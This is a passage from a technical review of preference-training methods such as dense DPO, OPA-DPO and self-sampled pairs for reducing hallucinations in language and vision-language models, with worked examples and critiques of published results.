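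Weighting individual tokens suits edited pairs better, since most of the problem comes from the words the two answers share. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) reweights tokens in one answer that closely match tokens in the other. *GAW-PO* points out that this method compares tokens without their context, so a wrong number counts as shared if the same number appears anywhere in the correct answer.

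Removing shared words from the loss altogether would take away the −0.7 push on "14", but it can also make the model worse. *TD-DPO* (2026), which trained models not to be sycophantic in autism therapy dialogues, compared full removal with keeping some weight on shared words. Full removal lowered the main score from 92.31 to 87.91 and made replies longer and more repetitive.

GAW-PO, from October 2026, keeps all the words but penalizes a rejected token less if its gradient points in the same direction as the chosen answers' gradients. With a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, it beat DPO by 0.97 points on average over 11 benchmarks. Its advantage grew as $\beta$ decreased, because DPO got sharply worse while GAW-PO kept improving. Its weights always fall between 0.27 and 0.73, which weakens the penalty on every rejected token, and some of the gain may come from that alone. In the doubling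 example, even the lowest weight would leave a push of about −0.12 on "14".

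## Human corrections of false image descriptions (RLHF-V)

The idea of giving extra weight to the words an edit changed predates these remedies. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applied it to errors that people had corrected by hand in the answers of vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. These models hallucinate, which here means they describe things the image doesn't show or get details such as counts and positions wrong. Human raters found hallucinations in 45.9% of answers from GPT-4V, a leading commercial model in 2023.

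### What the annotators changed

RLHF-V trained Muffin, which connects an image encoder to a language model with 13 billion parameters. Muffin answered about 1,400 prompts, and annotators replaced only the false segments of its answers. The corrected answer became the chosen one and Muffin's original the rejected one. Corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions 20.3% and numbers 16.5%.

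If a typical segment is two or three words long, the annotators changed about one word in ten, a much smaller edit than CLAIR's. They also edited only to make the description true.

### Three parts of a difference

Yu and colleagues justify this design by splitting the difference between a preferred and an inferior answer into three parts:

$$Y=Y_p+Y_s+Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behavior people want, such as truthfulness. $Y_s$ is spurious bias, like the emojis that models picked up in the DCRM experiments. $Y_n$ is linguistic noise, the many ways of saying the same thing, which doesn't mislead the model but takes more data to average out.

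If one description of a photo gets the clock right and the people wrong, and another does the reverse, annotators may disagree about which is better, and the one they prefer still contains an error. The two descriptions will also differ in wording throughout. A correction avoids these problems by fixing the error and keeping the rest of the wording, so $Y_n$ nearly disappears. Both answers also share Muffin's style, so $Y_s$ can only be small.

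The equation is conceptual, since nobody can measure its three parts separately. It may also understate the bias in corrections. Yu and colleagues say that corrections exclude spurious bias, but the edited answer is always the preferred one, as with CLAIR, so the model can learn the annotators' habits. If annotators tend to delete a doubtful object rather than replace it, the model can learn to mention fewer objects.

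### The dense DPO score

Yu and colleagues' variant of DPO, dense DPO, gives the corrected tokens extra weight. If $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens in an answer and $c$ the set of corrected ones, the answer's score is

$$S(y)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t\in u}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})+\gamma\sum_{t\in c}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right],\qquad N=|u|+\gamma\,|c|$$

This score replaces $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ in the DPO loss. The weight $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and Yu and colleagues set it to 5. Dividing by $N$ keeps an answer's length from affecting its score.

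Suppose Muffin writes "Three dogs sleep on the rug", the picture shows two dogs, and an annotator changes "Three" to "Two". With one token per word, there are five unchanged tokens and one corrected token, so $N=5+5\times1=10$. Let the model give "Three" a probability of 0.5, "Two" a probability of 0.25, and each of the other words 0.8 in both sentences. The scores are

$$S(\text{chosen})=\frac{5\log0.8+5\log0.25}{10}\approx-0.80,\qquad S(\text{rejected})=\frac{5\log0.8+5\log0.5}{10}\approx-0.46$$

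"Two" is one of six words but now has half the weight, so doubling its probability would raise the chosen answer's score by 0.35. Doubling the probability of "dogs" would raise the score by only 0.07 (if it were low enough to double). BMC later used the same idea with weights that depend on the model's confidence.

This helps with copied words after an edit, such as the "14" that plain DPO pushed down by 0.7 in the "7 14" example. A weight of 5 makes that push a fifth as large relative to the one on the corrected word, but doesn't remove it. Dense DPO also makes the words before the edit lose a little probability when the correction is longer than the error, because $N$ is then larger for the chosen answer and those words no longer cancel exactly.

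### Where the improvement came from

Besides training Muffin on the corrections, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned it on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions about images and human-written answers, because they suspected that Muffin's earlier training data had taught it to hallucinate. They also stopped cropping images during training, since cropping can cut out an object that the text mentions.

The table shows the percentage of answers that people judged to contain hallucinations. The first four rows use 146 prompts that Yu and colleagues assembled, and the last row uses MMHal-Bench, whose 96 prompts are mostly short questions.

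| Hallucination type | Muffin | VQAv2 tuning only | With corrections, plain DPO | With corrections, dense DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 74.7 | 65.1 | 57.5 | 55.5 |
| Objects | 33.6 | 34.3 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Positions | 16.4 | 17.1 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| Numbers | 26.0 | 17.1 | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| MMHal-Bench, all types | 68.8 | 58.3 | 54.2 | 52.1 |

Yu and colleagues' main claim is that 1,400 annotated samples cut the hallucination rate by 34.8%. That figure covers only objects, where the rate fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. Across all types of hallucination, the rate fell by 26%, and the corrections account for only half of that drop. Muffin hallucinated in 109 of the 146 answers, the model tuned on VQAv2 in 95, and the final model in 81. The VQAv2 tuning didn't reduce object hallucinations, so the corrections account for that improvement.

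VQAv2 tuning and the human corrections may have reduced hallucinations in different kinds of answers. The 146 prompts include all 96 from MMHal-Bench, and the other 50 ask for detailed descriptions. If the raters' labels are the same in both sets, which seems likely, VQAv2 tuning removed hallucinations from 10 of the 96 MMHal-Bench answers and 4 of the 50 descriptions. The corrections then removed them from another 6 answers and 8 descriptions. So the corrections helped most with long descriptions, which a model can learn less about from a dataset of short answers.

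On Object HalBench, an automatic test of detailed descriptions, the share of answers that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, slightly below GPT-4V's 13.6%. But GPT-4V named about twice as many objects per answer, so it had more chances to be wrong. The share of mentioned objects that didn't exist was about equal, at 7.5% for RLHF-V and 7.3% for GPT-4V. Results on LLaVA Bench, where GPT-4 scores the answers, only partly support Yu and colleagues' claim that their model became more truthful without becoming less helpful. Its conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6.

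### Dense DPO against plain DPO

There is little evidence that the extra weight on corrected words mattered. Plain DPO on the same corrections produced hallucinations in 84 of 146 answers, compared with 81 for dense DPO, which adds the weight. Both methods made object errors in the same number of answers. Dense DPO made position errors in six fewer answers and number errors in four more. These differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

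Dense DPO also differs from plain DPO in more than the weights, because it divides by $N$. Suppose that 6 of an answer's 64 words are corrected, so that $N=58+30=88$, and that training has produced a margin of 10, all of it from those 6 words. With Yu and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.5, plain DPO's common factor has then dropped from 0.5 to 0.007, and it has practically stopped learning from the pair. Dense DPO's factor is still 0.43 because of the division. Any advantage of dense DPO may therefore come from learning for longer.

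### Corrections against rankings

To compare corrections with ordinary preference data, Yu and colleagues replaced the corrections with 2,200 pairs that people had ranked for another project, LLaVA-RLHF. As the amount of data grew, hallucinations fell faster with corrections than with ranked pairs. The model did about as well with 200 corrections as with roughly ten times as many ranked pairs.

The gap is large, but the two datasets differ in more than the kind of feedback. The LLaVA-RLHF rankings were collected for a different model, while the corrections addressed Muffin's own mistakes, which gave them an advantage. A corrected answer also contained 2.65 fixes on average, and the number of pairs doesn't measure how long each one took to make.

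A smaller result suggests that it does matter which model's mistakes people correct. When Yu and colleagues applied their data and method to another model, LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, whereas the corrections alone had cut Muffin's rate by 15%. LLaVA started from a higher rate, though, so this isn't a clean comparison either.

Training on a stronger model's descriptions increased hallucination. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, and its hallucination rate for all types rose to 75.3%, slightly worse than Muffin's before any training. The model now mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, including many it couldn't recognize reliably, because it had learned GPT-4V's level of detail without its ability to perceive images. By contrast, an annotator who corrects Muffin's own description mostly keeps its level of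 detail.

### Marking errors without correcting them

An annotator could also underline "Three" without correcting it. This is less work, but it doesn't specify what the model should write instead, whereas a correction directly raises the probability of "Two". Suppose that "Three" has a probability of 0.5, "Two" 0.25, "Four" 0.15, and other words the remaining 0.1. If training reduces the probability of "Three" to zero and leaves the other logits unchanged, the model will write "Two" half the time and "Four" 30% of the time. If "Four" had been more likely than "Two" at the start, the penalty would mostly have replaced one wrong number with another.

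In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) tested labels without corrections on image descriptions. Annotators labelled the segments of 16,000 descriptions by InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", which covers subjective remarks about the scene. Training then raised the probability of accurate segments and lowered that of inaccurate ones. On 50 new images, the share of truthful content rose from 71% to 83%, but the descriptions became slightly more generic.

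When training also treated analysis as an error, the benefit disappeared and 70% of the content was truthful. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends with a sentence of analysis, and when training made that sentence less likely, the model kept going after it had run out of visible things to describe. The annotations marked what to avoid but didn't provide a better ending. Yu and colleagues criticize annotations that only mark text for the same reason.

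Marks can still be very useful for credit assignment. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by using reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 less toxic. One version of the model got a single reward for its whole text, while the other got a reward after each sentence for how much that sentence had changed the toxicity. Both versions used the same toxicity detector to compute rewards. The most toxic of four texts sampled per prompt had an average toxicity of 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Neither version had any replacement text, so the gain from sentence rewards came from information about where the problem was.

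In their main method, fine-grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), human annotators marked irrelevant and false passages in long answers to questions and noted missing information. Wu, Hu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of these three problems and used all three to train the model that wrote the answers. People preferred its answers to those from ordinary preference training in 30.5% of cases and preferred the ordinary ones in 24.5%. Fine-grained annotation and preference annotation each took about six minutes per question.

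The annotators also wrote a corrected version of every answer, but Wu, Hu and colleagues used these only to help build comparisons for the reward model that judges completeness. They could have run the ideal test of what replacement text adds by training one model on the marks and another on the corrections, with the same answers and annotators.

### Letting the model find its own replacement

Marks work better when the model keeps writing new answers during training. If it replaces "Three" with "Four", it gets another penalty, and it can eventually arrive at "Two" by trial and error. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used this approach for factual questions. In its method, RLFH, the current model splits its answer into single facts and checks each one against Wikipedia. The model also rates how informative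 each fact is, so that it can't earn a high reward by saying almost nothing. A program then assigns the reward for each fact to the token where that fact ends.

Factual accuracy improved more when rewards were placed more precisely. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of correct facts over three test sets was 63.9% before training. It rose to 64.7% with one reward per answer, 66.9% with one per sentence and 68.6% with one per fact. The order was the same for Qwen2.5-7B, but the gains were smaller.

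Wen and colleagues report that the models became more conservative. Qwen answered 59% of biography prompts after training, down from 73%. Its answers contained fewer wrong facts (15.5 instead of 23.1) but also fewer right ones (17.5 instead of 20.9). Leaving out a claim is the easiest way to avoid a penalty for it, and the best option for a model that doesn't know the right fact. But Llama gave more right facts and fewer wrong ones on the questions most like its training data, so marks don't always make a model leave facts out.

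### Penalizing only the faulty lines of a program

*IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) treated the two halves of an edited pair differently. GPT-4o wrote programs with tests, then repaired each failed program until it passed or reached the limit of five rounds. The repaired program became the chosen answer, and an earlier failed version became the rejected one. After filtering, the dataset, CodeFlow, had 59,302 pairs. An algorithm compared the two versions in each pair line by line to find what had changed.

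Their loss rewards every token of the repaired program but penalizes only the changed lines of the failed one. In the "7 14" example, "14" would get a push of +0.1 instead of −0.7, because the loss does not push the copied word down. It also pushes up the words before the edit.

Plain DPO on the same pairs left one model's average over nine coding scores unchanged at 45.5% and lowered another's from 49.3% to 47.0%. The new loss raised the two averages to 48.8% and 52.5%. These results fit the likelihood displacement that earlier work had found with small edits.

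The ablations show how much of the gain came from the replacement text. The scores are averages over four tests of basic programming.

| Training | CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 63.6 |
| SFT on the repaired programs | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Repaired program rewarded, changed lines penalized | 82.2 | 81.9 |

The loss behind the Qwen2.5 model's last score also includes an SFT term. Most of the improvement came from imitating working programs, and penalizing the errors added only about 1.5 points. GPT-4o wrote everything, including the mistakes, so the gain from SFT came partly from learning from a stronger programmer and not from repair alone. Some of the errors may also have been ones the models would never have made.

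The penalty still had to be limited to the erroneous lines of the rejected program, because penalizing one or two extra lines around each error lowered the scores. But when Wu, Li and colleagues also restricted the reward to the changed lines of the repaired program, the model lost its basic ability to write code. Rewarding the unchanged lines keeps the model writing complete programs, even though those lines don't show what was wrong.

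### From marks to corrections

Researchers have since looked for cheaper ways to get the replacement text. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a pipeline that automatically detects and rewrites hallucinations, and a training method that prioritizes the most severe ones.

People can also mark the errors and leave the rewriting to the model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to explain why. Llama then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. This produced 277 chains of revisions with 1,303 total steps. Marking a pair of answers took only 9% longer than choosing the better one.

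They trained Llama on several kinds of pairs from this data and had people compare the resulting models' answers. The table gives Elo ratings, which use wins and losses to place the models on a single scale.

| Training pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Two independent answers, ranked by a person | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 1525 |
| Original answer and its full rewrite | 1612 |
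| Each version and the next | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between the last row and the ranked answers corresponds to a win rate of about 73%. The ratings are rough because they rest on 263 comparisons, and the differences among the three kinds of edited pair could be chance. The models in the last three rows first had SFT on the rewritten answers, but this probably didn't matter much, because SFT alone scored 1377. A full rewrite, which changes several passages at once, did better than a single edit, so the smallest edit isn't obviously the best. Plain DPO sometimes failed completely on the step-by-step edits, and CH-Wang and colleagues used APO-down instead.

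In this method, people supplied only the location of each problem and a reason, and Llama could already write something better. That won't work when the model can't recognize that an image shows two dogs. Someone else then has to supply the word "Two", as Yu and colleagues' annotators did.

*onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a tool that lets annotators correct a model's output while writing very little themselves. The annotator replaces the first wrong token, the model continues from there, and the annotator corrects the next mistake the same way. In a small trial with 21 image descriptions, this took a median of 330 seconds per description, compared with 681 for editing the finished text. One reason is that a model often repeats a mistake later in its answer, and someone editing the finished text has to fix every instance.

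The trial also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Descriptions that people had edited had 36% higher perplexity than the model's own answers, while descriptions the model had continued itself had only 0.9% higher perplexity. The first figure supports the objection that RLHF-V's hand corrections are off-policy.

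## Corrected answers the model would not have written (OPA-DPO)

RLHF-V's annotators added words to Muffin's answers that Muffin had not generated. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can barely learn from such answers, even when the edit is minimal, because they are too improbable under the reference model. Their method, OPA-DPO (On-Policy Alignment followed by DPO), fine-tunes the model on the corrected answers before preference training. The method works well, but the theory behind it doesn't fit small edits.

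### Inserted errors, corrections and self-sampled pairs

Yang and colleagues sort earlier DPO methods for reducing hallucination into three classes. Some insert errors into a correct answer to make the rejected one, so the model learns to avoid mistakes it may never make. Others, including RLHF-V, have an expert correct the model's own answer, which targets real mistakes but makes the chosen answer off-policy. Methods in the last class pair two of the model's own samples. Both answers are on-policy, but if they share a mistake, training on the pair can't correct it.

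*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the only method in the last class. The model answers each prompt several times, and a language model splits every answer into single claims, such as that a clock shows 11:20. A second vision-language model judges each claim, and in each pair of answers, the one with fewer rejected claims becomes the chosen answer. The model trains on these pairs and then answers new prompts, and the cycle runs four times.

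Yang and colleagues compared the methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model. The table shows the percentage of image descriptions that mentioned an object that was not in the image. AMBER is a benchmark of 1,004 images, each with a list of the objects in it.

| Method | Source of the pairs | Training examples | AMBER | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 34.7 | 55.7 |
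| POVID | Inserted errors | 17,000 | 34.3 | 50.7 |
| HALVA | Inserted errors | 21,500 | 32.2 | 41.4 |
| HA-DPO | Corrections | 6,000 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| RLAIF-V | Self-sampled | 16,000 | 16.2 | 16.0 |

RLAIF-V did best by far, and Yang and colleagues credit its on-policy pairs. But it also collects fresh pairs in every round and uses a judge with 34 billion parameters. HA-DPO is a poor example of correction because even the rejected answer is not the model's own text. GPT-4 rewrites both answers in its own style, as Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*.

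Corrections worked much better with the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. HSA-DPO, which automatically detects and rewrites hallucinations, cut the AMBER rate from 31.8% to 13.4%. Peng and colleagues also report that plain DPO on HSA-DPO's data cut the Object HalBench rate from 46.0% to 6.7%. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO can't learn from rewritten answers.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues made a closer comparison, using RLHF-V's prompts to train LLaVA-1.5-7B. Self-sampled pairs reduced its hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 10.1%. The rate was 25.7% when they replaced the chosen answers with RLHF-V's human corrections, and 28.5% with RLHF-V's original pairs. However, they found no answers by LLaVA-1.5-7B in the RLHF-V data, so the annotators had corrected other models' mistakes. Replacing only the chosen answers also meant that the two answers in each pair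 were written independently and differed consistently in style.

### How improbable a correction is

Yang and colleagues' main argument starts from the KL divergence, which DPO's underlying goal penalizes:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,G(y)$$

Here $G(y)$ is again the answer's gain in log-probability over the reference model. If the reference model's probability for an answer approaches zero while the policy's stays above some positive value, the divergence goes to infinity. Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy can never learn an answer with a near-zero reference probability.

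That conclusion holds only for a probability of exactly zero, which softmax never produces. For any positive probability, the penalty is finite and grows only logarithmically as the probability shrinks. DPO's exact solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so a reward difference of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds between two answers by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$. Suppose the reference model makes an error 1,000 times as likely as its correction. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward difference of 0.69 in favour of the correction makes them equally likely. If the error is a million times as likely, the required difference is 1.38. DPO sets no upper limit on this difference.

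The probability of a whole answer is also a poor guide to whether the model would write it. Suppose the model writes an 80-token description that wrongly begins with "Three". It gave "Three" a probability of 0.5 and each of the other 79 tokens 0.7. An annotator changes "Three" to "Two", which had a probability of 0.001, and the other tokens keep their probability of 0.7. The table compares both versions with two answers by another writer. The average is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

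| Answer | Probability of the whole answer | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own description | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.70 |
| Same description with "Two" | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.65 |
| Another writer's description: 60 tokens at 0.7, 20 at 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.24 |
| Another writer's short answer: 5 tokens at 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 |

If Yang and colleagues' probability threshold for on-policy answers is low enough to admit the model's own description, it therefore also admits the short answer. The average per token ranks the answers more sensibly, but it doesn't show that the corrected description is improbable at only one of its 80 positions.

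### When the DPO weight vanishes

Yang and colleagues also discuss the common factor in DPO's gradient, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which starts at 0.5. They argue that the first update raises the log-probability of an off-policy answer so much that this factor drops to almost zero. Training on the answer then practically stops while the answer is still too improbable for the model to generate.

This can happen with the other writer's long description, though probably not in a single step. If training raises the probability of each of its 20 unlikely tokens from 0.01 to 0.1, the log-probability of the answer grows by 20 × log 10, or about 46. With $\beta=0.1$ and no change in the probability of the rejected answer, the factor is then 0.01. But the probability that the model produces all 20 tokens is still only 10⁻²⁰.

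The one-word correction doesn't have this problem. "Three" starts out 500 times as likely as "Two". When the two words become equally likely, the margin is log 500, about 6.2, and the factor has fallen only to 0.35. The pair's push on the two logits also doesn't depend on how unlikely "Two" was. The argument therefore applies much less to small edits than to edits that introduce many unlikely words.

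Peng and colleagues tested directly whether improbable text prevents learning. Their method, SENTINEL, samples several candidates for the next sentence of a description and uses two object detectors to find one that is correct and one that isn't. Training on 8,600 such pairs cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 4.3%. They then had GPT-4 rewrite both sentences of every pair in a different style, which made them much less probable under the model. Training on the rewritten pairs still cut the rate to 4.8%, but most of the gain on MM-Vet, a broader test of visual conversation, disappeared. The MM-Vet score rose from 31.1 to 32.6 with the original pairs and to 31.3 with the rewritten ones.

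### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

OPA-DPO begins by sampling the model's answers to 4,800 prompts from the RLAIF-V dataset. GPT-4V receives each answer with the image, the prompt and a reference answer. It scores the sampled answer's accuracy sentence by sentence and rewrites any errors with as few changes as possible. It also labels each error as either a misreading of the image or the wrong wording for something the model recognized correctly.

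The changes can still go well beyond the error. In an example from Yang and colleagues, GPT-4V replaces a potted plant with a vase of flowers on the mantel and adds a sentence about Christmas decorations that the model had left out. GPT-4V's feedback here also contains hallucinations.

The next step, on-policy alignment, is ordinary SFT for two passes on both the corrected answers and the reference answers. Yang and colleagues call the reference answers "ground truth", but these are the chosen answers from the RLAIF-V dataset, so models wrote them too.

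The fine-tuned model then becomes both the starting point and the new reference model for DPO. Each preference pair has either the corrected answer or the reference answer as the chosen answer, and the model's original sample as the rejected one. Yang and colleagues add two terms to the loss. One trains the model to give a good answer more probability when it sees the intact image than when 30% of the pixels are masked. The other, an anchor, discourages the model from lowering the probability of chosen answers. Without the image term, the 7-billion-parameter model got stuck repeating itself in 15.7% of AMBER descriptions, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

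If fine-tuning raises the probability of "Two" from 0.001 to 0.1 and leaves "Three" at 0.5, DPO has to overcome odds of five to one instead of 500 to one. Strictly speaking, though, the pairs are still off-policy, and that now includes the rejected answer, because the model generated it before fine-tuning.

OPA-DPO also weights sentences by their accuracy scores. Yang and colleagues say this concentrates the update on errors, as dense DPO does in RLHF-V, but the weights they list favor accurate sentences, giving 2.5 to a completely accurate sentence and 1.0 to a completely wrong one. A separate set of weights triples the influence of misread sentences in the image term. Neither set contributed much, since removing both raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AMBER rate only from 11.6% to 12.6%.

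### Results with and without fine-tuning

The table shows the percentage of descriptions with hallucinations after each stage alone and after both.

| Training | 7B, AMBER | 7B, Object HalBench | 13B, AMBER | 13B, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 55.7 | 31.8 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 31.3 |
| Preference training only | 22.6 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| Both (OPA-DPO) | 11.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 16.3 |

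Preference training without the fine-tuning step more than halved the smaller model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench, so the model did learn something from these pairs. Adding the fine-tuning step before preference training cut the remaining hallucinations by 43% to 53%.

Yang and colleagues report that OPA-DPO reduced hallucinations by a further 13.26% on AMBER and 5.39% on Object HalBench compared with the best earlier method, RLAIF-V. These percentages are the gap between the two methods divided by the untrained model's rate. OPA-DPO produced 28% fewer descriptions with hallucinations than RLAIF-V on AMBER and 19% fewer on Object HalBench, using less than a third as many training examples.

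OPA-DPO's advantage over RLAIF-V is smaller in a later comparison. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, measured hallucination rates of 13.7% for OPA-DPO and 15.8% for RLAIF-V on AMBER, and 8.6% for both on Object HalBench. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, RLAIF-V did better on MMHal-Bench's short questions, with hallucinations in 38% of its answers, compared with 45% for OPA-DPO.

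Part of OPA-DPO's improvement comes from the models mentioning fewer objects. The smaller model mentioned 51.6% of the objects in AMBER's images before training, 52.8% after fine-tuning and 47.9% after the full method. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their models become slightly conservative and leave out ambiguous details.

### A better starting point or a new reference model

OPA-DPO's gain could come from moving the reference model closer to the corrections, as Yang and colleagues argue. Or SFT on good answers and preference training could each reduce hallucinations independently. If each stage removed the same fraction of hallucinations whether or not the other had run, the AMBER rates after both would be 15.1% for the smaller model and 18.5% for the larger one. The actual rates were lower, at 11.6% and 12.8%. On Object HalBench, the same calculation gives 11.6% and 20.1%, and the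 actual rates were 13.0% and 16.3%. The stages therefore seem to reinforce each other in the larger model, but the evidence for the smaller one is mixed.

As evidence for the KL explanation, Yang and colleagues measured how far each stage moved the smaller model on 200 heavily corrected answers. The average divergence per token from the original model was 0.039 after DPO alone and 0.276 after SFT alone. They attribute the small DPO figure to the KL penalty. But DPO's learning rate also started at one twentieth of SFT's, which could explain the small change on its own. And when DPO followed SFT, it moved the model by only 0.025 and still halved the AMBER rate, so a small divergence on these answers doesn't mean that the model learned little from DPO.

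Changing the reference model resets every margin to zero, so the DPO factor starts at 0.5 again. If DPO started from the fine-tuned model but kept the original one as its reference, the hundredfold increase in the probability of "Two" would already count towards the margin, and the factor would start at 0.39. The reset therefore matters less for a small edit than the higher starting probability of the correct word, though it could matter a great deal for an answer with many unlikely words.

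Yang and colleagues could have tested this by running DPO from the fine-tuned model with each of the two reference models. They could also have fine-tuned on the reference answers alone to see whether the corrections were needed in the fine-tuning stage. Rafailov and colleagues had already recommended fine-tuning on the chosen answers before DPO when a preference dataset's answers come from an unavailable model, to reduce the mismatch between the data and the reference model.

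### Filtering the model's own answers

In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (December 2025), Yu, Xu and colleagues returned to self-sampled pairs and tried to fix their main weakness, which is that the chosen answer may still contain errors. The model answers each prompt five times, and a classifier estimates the probability that each answer contains a hallucination. The answer with the lowest probability becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the highest becomes the rejected one. If the classifier finds hallucinations in all five answers or in none, the prompt is discarded.

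The classifier is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and its input also includes a correct answer to the question. Its training labels came from DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model that compared 8,400 answers with known correct ones. A chosen answer may therefore still contain hallucinations that the classifier failed to detect.

In the first of two training rounds, the chosen answers were correct ones from existing datasets and the rejected answers were the model's own hallucinations. The second round used the filtered samples and gave more weight to pairs whose margin was near zero. The table shows Yu, Xu and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, as percentages of answers with hallucinations.

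| Method | AMBER | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 55.0 | 61 |
| RLAIF-V | 16.2 | 14.7 | 38 |
| OPA-DPO | 11.4 | 14.0 | 45 |
| Filtered samples, first round | | 48.7 | 50 |
| Filtered samples, both rounds | 13.6 | 12.3 | 30 |

Filtered samples beat OPA-DPO clearly on short questions and slightly on Object HalBench, but not on AMBER. The 13-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell to 25%, below GPT-4V's 28%.

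Yu, Xu and colleagues tested the value of on-policy answers by repeating the second round with dataset answers as the chosen ones. They left the extra weights out of both versions. The rate on Object HalBench was 24.3% with dataset answers and 13.7% with the model's own. This is good evidence that the model's own answers work better than independently written ones, but it doesn't show how either compares with minimal corrections, which would keep most of the model's wording.

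### The token-level explanation

Yu, Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that off-policy training leaves the model's dominant hallucination in place. They consider one position where the most likely token is wrong, and train the model on a different token supplied by another writer. According to the proof, the gap in probability between the wrong token and any token other than these two, including a correct one, never shrinks.

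The proof has a sign error. Suppose the picture shows two dogs and the other writer's answer begins "A pair of dogs". The model gives "Three" a probability of 0.5, "Two" 0.25 and "A" 0.15, with the remaining 0.1 spread over many other tokens. SFT pushes the logit for "A" up by 0.85, for "Three" down by 0.5 and for "Two" down by 0.25. If the logits change by exactly these amounts, "A" rises to 0.37, "Three" falls to 0.32 and "Two" falls to 0.21. The gap between "Three" and "Two" shrinks from 0.25 to 0.11, and "A", which begins a correct description, becomes the most likely token.

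A weaker version of the claim holds. With small enough steps, this training alone never makes "Two" more likely than "Three", so the model can learn the other writer's phrasing without learning to correct its own answer. But the proof explicitly excludes the token the model trains on. When an annotator changes "Three" to "Two", "Two" is that token, and training directly raises its probability. The proof also covers only SFT, whereas DPO on the edited pair lowers the probability of "Three" too.

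### Corrections the model rarely samples

Self-sampling can teach a correction only if the model sometimes produces it. If "Two" has a probability of 0.25, at least one of five samples will include it 76% of the time. If its probability is 0.001, that falls to 0.5%, and the filter will usually discard the prompt. A human correction always includes the word. Self-sampling is therefore least likely to find the corrections that Yang and colleagues consider too improbable to learn.

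Nam and Jeong give the model a hint to make good samples more likely. Another model compares the image with synthetic versions of it and lists the objects they share. The model in training writes several descriptions with this list in its prompt, and a judge picks the best and worst for DPO, which uses the prompt without the list. This reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score on five hallucination measures from 25.2 to 3.7. When three stronger models wrote the descriptions instead, the averages were between 11.2 and 16.0. In those runs, the rejected descriptions contained the stronger models' mistakes instead of LLaVA's own, so the difference doesn't come only from the wording of the chosen descriptions.

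*Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations* (2024) also edits answers, but uses only the model's own words. It generates alternatives for each topic in an answer and replaces selected parts with them, so the edited pairs can stay close to what the model would write. In Nam and Jeong's tests, this method left hallucinations in 20.4% of descriptions on AMBER and 11.0% on Object HalBench, more than either RLAIF-V or OPA-DPO.

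## Errors inserted into correct answers (RISE and TOPL)

An editor can also insert an error into a correct answer, using the original as the chosen answer and the damaged copy as the rejected one. This is much easier than correcting an error, because almost any change to a number in a calculation makes it wrong. The editor therefore doesn't need to know more than the model being trained. If that model wrote the correct answer, the chosen answer is on-policy. Only the rejected answer then contains unfamiliar text, and training lowers the probability of that text anyway.

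The method needs a correct answer to start from. As with self-sampled pairs, a model can supply one only for questions it sometimes gets right. Yang and colleagues raised another objection, that the inserted errors may be ones the model would never make.

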